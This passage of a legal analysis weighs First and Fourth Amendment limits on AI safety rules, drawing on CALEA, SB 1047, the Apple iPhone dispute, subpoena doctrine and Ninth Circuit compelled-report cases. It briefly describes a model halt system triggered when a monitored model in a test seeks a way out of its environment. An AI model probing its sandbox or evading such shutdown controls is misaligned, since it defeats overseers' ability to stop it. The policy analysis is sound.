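In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), Judge David Tatel threw out all four additions and sent them back to the FCC. He found that the agency hadn't explained how they fit the statute's definition of call-identifying information or why they justified their cost. By the agency's own conservative estimate, they would raise costs by more than 45 percent. He also found that the agency had failed to protect bank account numbers and similar digits. When an FCC lawyer said the agency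 had approached privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying", Tatel replied that neither could replace reasoned decisionmaking. He upheld two capabilities in the industry's own standard, including one that identifies the antenna tower nearest to a mobile phone. The FCC reinstated the four additions in 2002 with a fuller explanation.

The second case was about which companies CALEA covers. In 2005 the FCC extended the act to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary phone network. The American Council on Education and others objected that the act exempts "information services" and that the FCC had already classified broadband as one under a different statute.

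The D.C. Circuit upheld the extension 2–1 in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The majority reasoned that one service can both transmit data and provide information, and that CALEA covers the transmission part. Judge Harry Edwards dissented and called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". The majority deferred to the agency under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a similar extension would be harder to defend in court today.

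The plaintiffs in both cases argued about statutory authority, privacy and cost, and none made a compelled speech claim. The absence of that claim is somewhat better evidence than the lack of suits by banks, because the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation know the First Amendment well and don't depend on a regulator's goodwill. But they were mainly worried about customers' privacy, and the courts had no compelled speech claim to decide.

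CALEA also leaves out the businesses with the best speech arguments. Its exemption for information services expressly includes electronic publishing and messaging, and would probably cover a chatbot too. The act is therefore stronger precedent for technical mandates on companies that carry other people's messages than for mandates on a company whose product composes text.

### Salt Typhoon and the FCC's reversal

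News reports in September 2024 revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into American phone companies. The group used publicly known weaknesses to break into at least eight companies. According to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), the hackers gained access to the wiretap and data requests that CALEA makes possible.

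In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required phone companies to secure their networks. It reasoned that a provision allowing only authorized people to activate an interception also requires the company to keep everyone else out. The FCC said a company was unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed making a wide range of communications companies write and carry out cybersecurity plans.

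That November, the agency withdrew both the ruling and the proposal. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives several legal reasons. The provision covers interceptions within a company's "switching premises", not its whole network. CALEA also appears to leave direct enforcement to the courts, so the FCC would need to adopt rules before it could enforce such a duty itself. The agency added that phone companies had voluntarily agreed to patch their equipment faster and share more information. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, calling the new approach "governing by hope rather than by duty" in a statement the FCC published with the order.

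The majority has the better reading of "switching premises". But Gomez had a point about enforcement, because a voluntary promise gives the agency little basis to act if a company breaks it. This dispute, too, was about the statute and not the First Amendment.

The break-ins also show that a required capability can create a new danger, since a system that gives the police access attracts spies too. An AI shutdown system would have the same weakness, because an attacker who took control of it could turn off a model that hospitals or power companies relied on.

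### California's attempt at a shutdown duty

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant being able to stop the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. The bill didn't set a specific time limit for a "prompt" shutdown.

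Developers who release their model weights publicly objected to an earlier draft because they can't turn off copies on other people's computers. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and to describe in their safety protocols when they would order one. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers using the clusters to train or run models.

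Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, without citing free speech. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

A July 2025 draft of Wiener's later bill, SB 53, was milder. It would have required a large developer to state in its published safety protocol whether it could promptly shut down the model copies it owned and controlled. The enacted law dropped even that requirement, and developers need only describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

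The July draft would have been cheaper to comply with than SB 1047, but its shutdown provision would have been more exposed to a First Amendment challenge. SB 1047 would have required developers to build a shutdown capability, while the draft would have let them go without one if they publicly disclosed that. This disclosure would be compelled speech on an embarrassing subject, though a state could argue that whether a shutdown capability exists is purely factual.

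None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to be able to shut down a model. But if a large developer promises a shutdown capability in its framework, California law already requires it to keep that promise.

### What a halt system does

OpenAI described its own shutdown system in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains the central part, which tracks the models running on the company's research computers and can stop them. This part covers models producing output for training, tests or data processing, including those working as agents.

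OpenAI's Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of staff deciding to stop a job. Staff might do so, for example, after a monitoring program notices that a model in a test is looking for a way out of its enclosed environment. OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do, during which a fast agent could do a lot of damage. Control Room would have met only part of SB 1047's definition, because it is a system for research computers and the bill also covered models serving the public. Still, it shows that a legislature could set a meaningful technical requirement. Without specifying any code, a statute could require a developer to be able to stop a model's output within one minute of deciding to do so, even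 if the halt system breaks.

### Apple's objection to writing code

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but couldn't unlock it, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to provide software that would turn off the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically.

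The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. Apple asked her to withdraw the order. It argued mainly that Congress had never authorized such a demand, and it cited CALEA's limits as evidence. It also made a First Amendment argument:

- Several courts had treated computer code as speech.
- The software didn't exist, so engineers would have to write it. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten people between two and four weeks.
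- Apple believed that the software would endanger all its customers, so the government was forcing it to express a view it rejected.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation added in a supporting brief that Apple would have to digitally sign the code, because iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed. The group called this a compelled endorsement.

The government answered that the order concerned a product's functions and that nobody outside Apple needed to see the code. The day before the March 2016 hearing, it asked for a postponement because someone had offered another way into the phone. The method worked, and the judge withdrew the order without deciding any of Apple's arguments. In a Brooklyn drug case that February, another magistrate judge had refused to make Apple unlock a phone, but he based his decision on the All Writs Act. That dispute also ended early when someone gave investigators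 the passcode.

An AI developer could use most of Apple's argument against a shutdown mandate. Its engineers would have to write the shutdown software, and the company might sincerely think that a central off switch makes its models less safe.

CALEA names required capabilities but forbids the police to dictate designs, and SB 1047 did much the same. The usual defense of such functional requirements is that they leave the code to the company. The order to Apple weakens this defense because it was also fairly functional. It listed what the software had to do and allowed Apple to propose another method if the government agreed.

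A better reply is that the code in a shutdown system instructs a machine and need not communicate anything to a person. When courts had called code speech, the programmers generally wanted other people to read or use it. Even in such a case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court treated the code as speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A developer that could meet the shutdown deadline by cutting power to the computers might not even need to write new code.

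Apple's theory is also hard to confine because it could reach older safety rules. Since 1982, federal rules have required the blade of a walk-behind power mower to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the control. It would be strange if that rule became compelled speech because a manufacturer used software to comply. Apple's situation was also unusual because the government wanted one company to build a tool to defeat its own product's security. A general duty to install an off switch looks much more like the mower rule.

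If an official ordered a developer to use the switch on a public chatbot, however, the developer and its users could argue that the state was silencing speech, and the state would need a strong justification. CALEA separates building a capability from using it. Phone companies must build the wiretap capability in advance, but the government needs separate legal authority for each wiretap. SB 1047's capability requirement also left the first decision to shut down a model to the developer.

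## How far regulators may inspect compliance documents

A duty to keep a document is legally separate from a duty to hand it over. Los Angeles, for example, required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. Motel owners challenged only the last requirement, and they won at the Supreme Court in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the majority that the opinion did not call into question the duty to keep the records.

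An AI developer could likewise keep the full version of its safety framework in its files and refuse to show it to an attorney general. It might rely on the First Amendment, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, or the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, though the Fifth would help it least.

### Self-incrimination and required records

William Shapiro, a fruit and produce wholesaler, kept sales records because wartime price rules required him to. He turned them over in response to a subpoena, and the government used them to prosecute him for breaking the same rules. He argued that the privilege against self-incrimination protected him, but the Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). It held that the privilege covers private papers but not records that a business must keep under a valid regulation.

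This rule is called the *required records doctrine*. Without limits, it would let a legislature abolish the privilege by ordering criminals to keep diaries. The Court set limits in 1968, in two cases about federal taxes on gambling, which was then a crime in nearly every state. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 154 Appeal Brief Required Records* takes three conditions from one of them, *Grosso v. United States*:

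1. The government's purpose in requiring the records is essentially regulatory, not criminal.
2. The records contain the type of information that the business would ordinarily keep.
3. The records have "public aspects" that make them comparable to public documents.

The gambling taxes failed because Congress had directed them almost entirely at people "inherently suspect of criminal activities", as the Supreme Court put it.

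The doctrine still matters to individuals. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, has held that taxpayers must give the Internal Revenue Service the records that the Bank Secrecy Act requires them to keep, at least in a civil investigation. Every other appeals court to consider the question had already ruled the same way, though the Supreme Court has never directly decided it.

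A safety framework would probably meet the three conditions, since the state's purpose is regulatory and the largest developers wrote frameworks before any law required them. But a court is unlikely to apply those conditions to a framework, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), reasoning that the state may examine a corporation's books because the corporation is "a creature of the State." It later extended the rule to labor unions and a three-person law firm.

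The company's officers can't use their own privilege to protect its files either. Randy Braswell ran his business under his own name until he incorporated it in 1980. A grand jury later subpoenaed the books of his two companies. Braswell argued that handing them over would incriminate him because it would amount to admitting that the records existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument from an unincorporated businessman in 1984, but in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) it rejected Braswell's 5–4 because he held the records as the companies' agent. Prosecutors could use the books against him but could not tell a jury that he had handed them over.

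A state can't use the reasoning in *Hale* to defeat a free speech claim, because corporations have First Amendment rights. The Court in *Hale* also recognized that a corporation can invoke the Fourth Amendment, and called the subpoena in that case far too sweeping.

### Inspectors without a warrant

On September 11, 1975, an OSHA inspector walked into Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the employees' work area. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had. The company had come up in OSHA's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow refused to let him into the work area.

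In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that a business owner could refuse to admit an OSHA inspector who had no warrant. Justice Byron White wrote that the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, noting that searches of merchants' premises had helped to provoke the American Revolution. But OSHA can get a warrant much more easily than the police can. The agency doesn't need probable cause to believe that the business broke a rule. It only has to show that it chose the business under reasonable legislative or administrative standards, and a neutral plan for inspecting a certain share of an industry each year could be enough. A judge can also issue the warrant without notifying the owner, so the inspector can still arrive by surprise.

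White left an exception for *closely regulated industries*, whose owners know about the close supervision when they enter the business. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which involved an automobile junkyard, the Court set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also make inspections certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant, in part by limiting inspectors' discretion.

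Los Angeles argued in *Patel* that hotels were a closely regulated industry, but the Supreme Court disagreed 5–4. Sotomayor wrote that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Licensing, taxes and sanitary rules were not enough to add hotels to the list, since nearly every business faces something similar. The ordinance would have failed *Burger*'s second and third conditions anyway. Police could preserve surprise by getting a warrant without notice to the hotel or by guarding the register until a hearing, and the ordinance did not limit which hotels they searched or how often.

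The ordinance's basic defect was that an owner who refused a search could be jailed for up to six months without first getting a chance to object. Even if police searched one hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, Sotomayor wrote, the owner could refuse the next search only "at his or her own peril". The Court therefore required that ordinary administrative searches allow an opportunity for *precompliance review*, in which a neutral decision-maker can consider the owner's objection before the owner faces a penalty. The decision-maker may be an administrative law judge, and a review is necessary only if someone objects. Rory Little concluded in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the decision appeared to narrow the closely regulated exception.

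Frontier AI would be hard to add to the list, because the exception depends partly on a history of regulation, and even California's AI law took effect only in January 2026. That law also creates no inspection program whose regularity a judge could assess. A state could still argue that models capable of helping to build weapons pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", which Sotomayor said the four listed industries do and hotels do not. Nuclear power isn't on the Court's list either, but a reactor operator fits the exception's reasoning much better because it accepts intensive federal supervision to get a license.

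### Why subpoenas are easier

An agency can issue an *administrative subpoena*, which orders a business to produce documents, without going to a judge. In January 1982, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Donovan v. Lone Steer*, Labor Department officer Al Godes telephoned a motel and restaurant in Steele, North Dakota, and asked its manager to have the time and payroll records ready the next morning. Godes then served a subpoena, and the business insisted that he needed a warrant.

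The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Labor Department in 1984. Godes had entered only the public lobby, and the business could challenge the subpoena in court before suffering any penalty. The Los Angeles ordinance gave motel owners no such opportunity, and even the owners in *Patel* accepted that the police could use administrative subpoenas to see their registers.

Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a court will generally enforce an agency's subpoena without probable cause if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court said that an agency may investigate merely to satisfy itself that a corporation is obeying the law. A business can persuade a judge to narrow an overly broad or burdensome subpoena, but it rarely defeats one entirely. The Justice Department counted about 335 federal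 administrative subpoena powers in 2002.

### Disclosures that expose associations

In the Fourth Amendment cases, courts give little attention to what the documents reveal about people's beliefs. That became the main issue when Alabama demanded the NAACP's membership lists in the 1950s. The state was trying to expel the group, whose members faced threats of violence and economic reprisals. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred the demand, because exposing the members would deter people from joining and the state had no interest strong enough to justify that effect.

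In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the principle to a routine filing. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year. The state said it needed the lists to detect fraud and would keep them confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website. An expert for the foundation found he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address.

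Chief Justice John Roberts applied *exacting scrutiny*, which requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Unlike strict scrutiny, the test doesn't require the government to choose the least restrictive means. Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that made exacting scrutiny the general standard for compelled disclosure of associations, but six agreed that California's rule failed it.

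Roberts accepted that preventing charity fraud was important, but the trial court had not found "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting the lists in advance had helped an investigation. California could instead have sent a subpoena or an audit letter to a charity it suspected, but it had not considered doing so and collected sensitive information from every charity because that was convenient.

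The 2021 decision limits states' ability to defend disclosure requirements by promising confidentiality. In *Sindel* and *Full Value Advisors*, lower courts gave weight to the fact that only the government would read the information. But confidentiality isn't enough protection when the information reveals who supports a cause, because people may fear the officials themselves or expect a leak. The decision doesn't overturn the earlier rulings, since neither case rested on evidence that a filing would scare supporters away.

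### What *First Choice* decided

A targeted subpoena seemed fairly safe, since Roberts had recommended it as the alternative. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions or refer clients for them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026), the subpoena demanded 28 categories of documents, including the name, address, telephone number and employer of every donor except those who had given through one particular webpage. The attorney general had earlier set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force" and warned consumers about organizations that allegedly gave misleading information about abortion.

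First Choice sued in federal court. The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that the group had suffered no injury because no state judge had yet ordered it to comply. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donor information can injure a group as soon as the government makes it. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that First Choice had submitted declarations saying the subpoena made donors less likely to give. The attorney general's promises of confidentiality did not remove the injury.

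The Court decided only that First Choice had *standing*, meaning an injury sufficient to bring its case. As King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) stresses, the Court did not decide whether the subpoena violated the First Amendment, and it sent the case back to the Third Circuit. A developer can therefore cite the decision to argue that a federal court should immediately hear its First Amendment objection to a subpoena for its safety documents, but not as proof that the subpoena is unlawful. To make that argument, it would need evidence that the demand had discouraged some protected activity.

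### One demand to an AI developer

Suppose an employee of an AI developer tells California's attorney general that the company tested its latest model for bioweapons risk for two weeks instead of the promised four, and that the model scored above a danger threshold the company had redacted from its public framework. The attorney general asks for the unredacted framework and all the company's safety test results.

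Inspecting a company's offices without a warrant would be the riskiest approach, because AI is probably not a closely regulated industry. A subpoena is much safer. California's attorney general already has a general power to subpoena business records during an investigation, and a company that refuses can put its objections to a judge before facing a penalty, as *Patel* requires.

The developer would have trouble arguing that the subpoena compels speech, because it only requires copies of documents the developer has already written. The developer's objection to having to write a framework is a challenge to the statute rather than the subpoena. Even if that challenge succeeded, the attorney general could probably still subpoena test results that the developer produced for its own purposes, as long as they were relevant to another valid law, such as a ban on deceiving customers.

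The request for *all* test results is the weakest part of the demand. The table separates it from the stronger parts and adds two items an investigator might be tempted to include.

| Item demanded | Developer's best objection | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted framework | The secret score is commercially valuable and could help someone evade the safeguards | Disclosure to officials, with limits on who may see it |
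| Dates and results of the latest model's bioweapons tests | The results contain dangerous biological details | Disclosure, perhaps with those details removed |
| Every safety test on every model | Most have nothing to do with the suspected violation | A judge narrows the request |
| Names of outside scientists who ran the tests | Exposure could deter scientists from taking part | Disclosure only if investigators need to interview them |
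| Messages with advocacy groups about AI legislation | The demand exposes political associations | A strong First Amendment objection |

The state's safest course is to limit the subpoena to the latest model and the two promises in question, explain in writing why it needs each item, and leave out anything about lobbying. The statute's five-year retention rule covers the unredacted framework but doesn't clearly cover raw test results, so the attorney general should tell the company early not to delete those results.

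The developer would have a stronger case if the attorney general's subpoena looked like retaliation for protected speech. For example, the company could argue retaliation if the subpoena arrived a week after its chief executive testified against an AI bill and no employee had reported a violation. *First Choice* would then help the company get into federal court, although it would still have to prove the retaliation.

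A state might prefer to make every large developer file its unredacted framework automatically, and New York's new office may consider doing so. The Fourth Amendment is a smaller obstacle to this requirement, since the Supreme Court upheld routine bank reports in *California Bankers*. Developers would compare the requirement to California's collection of charities' donor lists. The comparison is fairly weak, because a framework describes how a company controls its models and doesn't identify political supporters. Officials could also plausibly read every filing, since they would come from a handful of developers rather than 60,000 charities. New York should still keep a record of how it uses the frameworks, because California lost partly because it hardly ever used the files it collected.

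California's leaks of donor lists, which exposed the donors, also give a developer a reasonable argument about security, because a stolen framework might show a weapons maker which safeguards to evade. The developer could offer to let investigators read the most sensitive pages at its offices without copying them. Illinois allows developers to set the same condition for their auditors. An attorney general who only needs to compare one test result with one secret score would have little reason to refuse the offer.

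## Risk reports that courts have treated as compelled speech

In 2022 and 2023 California passed four laws that required companies to write new reports, whereas a subpoena normally covers documents that a company already has. The Ninth Circuit has since found that at least part of each law's reporting requirement probably violates the First Amendment. Its decisions bind the federal trial judges in California, who would hear any federal suit against SB 53.

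The court reached these results in three appeals over preliminary injunctions, so the judges were deciding who was likely to win, usually on a limited factual record.

### Assessing harm to children

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required a business to write an assessment answering eight questions before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. One question was whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". Others covered harmful contacts, algorithms, targeted advertising and features that keep children online. The business then had to write a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks before any child used the service. The attorney general could request copies, but the assessments stayed confidential.

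NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued. California argued that the assessments were incidental to protecting children from excessive data collection. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith replied that the provision's primary effect was to compel speech, which distinguished it from the recruiting notices in *FAIR*. He added that a state can't shield a speech requirement from challenge by bundling it with rules about conduct.

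California also stressed that only the state would read the assessments. Smith answered that the state had cited no authority showing that confidentiality takes a required report outside the First Amendment, and he cited the Supreme Court's 2021 decision on charity donor lists. That decision fits imperfectly, because the charities were worried about exposing their supporters rather than having to write an opinion. Smith did not discuss *Sindel* or *Full Value Advisors*, where the government was the only audience. A state that relied on those cases might do better, though neither involved a duty to predict harm.

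Confidentiality helped California slightly when the court next considered whether the law was narrowly tailored. Smith accepted that confidentiality reduced the burden on companies, but noted that confidential assessments may do little to inform the public about how companies use children's data.

He applied strict scrutiny because the assessments made businesses give opinions on a controversial subject, and because the duty to reduce the risks made them censor material for the state. California replied that the law only concerned data practices, and that a company could assess the risk of exposure without deciding what is harmful. But in California's own example, a student researches eating disorders for a school project, and the service's profiling then shows the student more material on the subject. The company can't say whether this is a risk until it decides which material about eating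 disorders harms children.

The requirement probably failed strict scrutiny because California had less restrictive options. It could have encouraged companies to offer content filters, taught parents to use them, and enforced existing criminal laws.

### Assessments the court did not condemn

An outside group warned that this reasoning would endanger privacy assessments across the country. Smith disagreed, writing that a duty to measure "certain types of risks" and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem". He objected to this law because the risk it covered was children seeing disfavored speech. He left open whether California could require a narrower assessment covering only the collection of sensitive data or features that prolong use.

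This passage is the most useful part of the opinion for a state defending another kind of risk report, but it is tentative and wasn't necessary to the result. Smith also chose an easy example of an acceptable duty, a California privacy rule that requires large data businesses to count how many people ask them to delete or correct their information. The same privacy statute also calls for risk assessments, which would have been a closer comparison, but he mentioned those only in passing.

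After the trial judge blocked the whole act a second time, the Ninth Circuit lifted much of that order on March 12, 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026). NetChoice had challenged the act *on its face*, meaning in general rather than as applied to one company, but it hadn't shown what range of businesses and activities the act covered. The court kept the limits on manipulative designs and on using children's data blocked because they were too vague. The assessment requirement was not at issue and remains blocked.

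The two rulings suggest that a required report is easier to challenge on its face than a rule about conduct. Every covered business had to answer the same question about harmful content, so the court in 2024 didn't need to know much about any of them. An age-checking rule, by contrast, might affect a game, a shop and a social network quite differently.

### Content moderation in the state's categories

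The same three judges heard *X Corp. v. Bonta* on the same day in July 2024. The law at issue, AB 587, required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to post their terms of service and send the attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether and how the terms defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism, misinformation and foreign political interference. It also had to describe the company's policies on each category and count the posts flagged in it.

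X, formerly Twitter, lost in the trial court, which followed the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits in applying *Zauderer* and found the reports purely factual because the law only required companies to describe policies they already had. The appeals court reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). It accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but held that the platform's opinions about those terms are not. A company that says whether it treats posts about election fraud as misinformation takes a side in a political argument.

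California called the law a transparency measure about a product, but Smith thought it mattered what companies had to disclose. A law requiring a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations would not compel commercial speech, he reasoned, even if some customers wanted the information. California also argued that no company had to adopt any of the six categories. He thought this made little difference, because a company that defined none of them would still have to report that fact and would face criticism for it.

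The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had used *Zauderer* to assess disclosure rules for platforms in Texas and Florida. Smith distinguished those laws because they required companies to explain how they moderate content but did not list controversial subjects. He did not decide whether California could keep AB 587's general questions, such as how a company responds to users' complaints.

His discussion of strict scrutiny is brief, and California never argued that the law could pass that test. He suggested that a company could disclose whether it moderates a category without having to define the category, or publish a sample of removed posts. But he didn't say that either alternative would be constitutional.

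The parties settled in early 2025. The settlement declared the blocked provisions unconstitutional and required California to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Xed Out* records that the trial court entered final judgment in March, which made the block permanent. Companies must still publish their terms and report changes to the state twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*.

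### California's two climate laws

Governor Newsom signed both climate laws on October 7, 2023. SB 253, written by Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 sets the threshold at $500 million and requires companies to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. They must publish the report on their websites and describe how they will reduce those risks, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025). The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

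SB 253 divides emissions into three groups, called scopes. Take a company that cans tomatoes:

- Scope 1 is the gas it burns in its own boilers.
- Scope 2 is the emissions behind the electricity it buys.
- Scope 3 is nearly everything else connected with the product, such as the diesel that independent farmers and truckers burn, or the fuel that customers use to heat the soup.

Under SB 261, the same company would have to consider whether drought will make tomatoes scarce, whether a future carbon tax would raise its costs, and what it plans to do about either.

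The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over SB 253 and SB 261 in January 2024. Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law in August 2025, finding that both regulate commercial speech. The challengers appealed and also asked the Supreme Court for an emergency order, but withdrew that request on November 18, 2025 (*Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Lauren Sanchez*, 2025). The same day, the Ninth Circuit's *Order re Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025) put SB 261 on hold during the appeal and left SB 253 in force.

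The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on November 9, 2026. The majority, in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, allowed Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting to go ahead but found that the Scope 3 reporting requirement and all of SB 261 are probably unconstitutional.

### Why the company's own emissions passed

The Ninth Circuit majority treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and matter to potential investors and lenders. The court compared the figures to "product warnings in capital markets" because high emissions may signal lower returns, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

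This is a fairly broad view of commercial speech. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit described only limited exceptions to the rule that commercial speech proposes a transaction, such as contract negotiations and warnings on retail products. Comparing emissions figures to product warnings places them within those exceptions. According to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, the challengers had argued that the reports weren't "closely tethered" to any transaction because they cover every product a company makes and appear outside advertising.

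The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. California offered three interests. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how each one fared:

- Giving investors accurate information was a substantial interest, and the reports directly advanced it.
- So was reducing emissions. The majority credited studies that found cuts of about 7 to 8 percent where governments had made companies report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions.
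- Preventing misleading speech failed for lack of evidence. California said some companies advertise their environmental virtue while lobbying against climate laws, but the majority didn't think this was inherently misleading, and nothing in the record showed that companies that discuss climate change routinely deceive people.

The studies gave California evidence that disclosure could help. The federal government lacked such evidence in the conflict minerals case, where Congress had held no hearings on the question. A reduction of 7 or 8 percent is modest, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a law to solve the whole problem.

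The challengers said California could have covered only public companies, or estimated emissions itself. The majority rejected both arguments.

### Why supply-chain emissions failed

Because Scope 3 figures describe what other people do, the majority considered them "insufficiently tethered" to the reporting company's own operations and capital transactions to be commercial speech, and so applied strict scrutiny.

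The canning company doesn't know how much diesel each farmer burns, so it would have to ask hundreds of suppliers or rely on industry averages. The majority thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden. It also thought the connection between a supplier's emissions and an investor's decision was too remote. California had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, and the studies on the other two scopes couldn't substitute for it.

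State-generated estimates had not helped the challengers on Scope 1 and Scope 2, but they now counted against California, as did voluntary reporting. The level of scrutiny explains the change, since usually only strict scrutiny requires a state to use a milder alternative that would achieve its purpose.

Voluntary reporting is a weak alternative to a mandatory report because the companies with the worst figures are the least likely to volunteer them. If courts always accept voluntary reporting as an alternative, hardly any disclosure law can survive strict scrutiny.

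### Why forecasts of climate risk failed

The majority objected to the kind of thinking SB 261 required. Emissions reports record what has already happened, but in a climate-risk report a company must also predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should affect its business model and planning. WilmerHale quotes the majority's conclusion that SB 261 compels "subjective ideological assessments". According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the reasoning, the law made companies express value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject within a state-prescribed framework.

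SB 261 then failed strict scrutiny. California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure to inform investors, and it could have limited emissions directly if it wanted to reduce them. It also hadn't shown that the risk reports would reduce emissions.

The description "ideological" fits some parts of these reports much better than others. A prediction by the canning company that Congress will tax carbon is a political forecast, but a report that a river could flood its warehouse is the kind of risk assessment its insurer makes every year. The court found all of SB 261 probably unconstitutional, so nobody yet knows how it would treat a law that required companies to report only on floods, fires and drought. The ruling also doesn't settle whether requiring predictions alone would trigger strict scrutiny, because SB 261 required both predictions and value judgments.

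### The dissent and the next steps

Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined both of Smith's 2024 opinions, agreed with part of the result in *Sanchez* and dissented from the rest, so only Judge Kiyo Matsumoto fully supported Nguyen's opinion. WilmerHale thought the split made further review likely and estimated that the deadline for asking the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case was about November 23. No public report of such a petition seems to have appeared by early December.

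The trial court must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it isn't, California will probably lose the power to enforce any of SB 253, including the Scope 1 and Scope 2 duties that the Ninth Circuit allowed. The first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due on November 10, the day after the ruling. The trial court also still has to rule on the merits of both climate laws, and each side can offer new evidence.

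### The features that counted

The table compares the five kinds of report on three features that the judges emphasized.

| Report | Does the answer take a side in a political dispute? | Is it a forecast? | Is it about other people's conduct? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | Yes, on which content is harmful | Yes | Partly, since it covers what others post | Blocked |
| Content moderation categories | Yes, on terms such as hate speech | No | Partly, since it covers the treatment of users' posts | Permanently blocked |
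| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | No | No | No, in the majority's view | In force |
| Scope 3 emissions | Not the main objection | No, but often an estimate | Yes | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risk | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it covers future laws and lawsuits | Probably unconstitutional |

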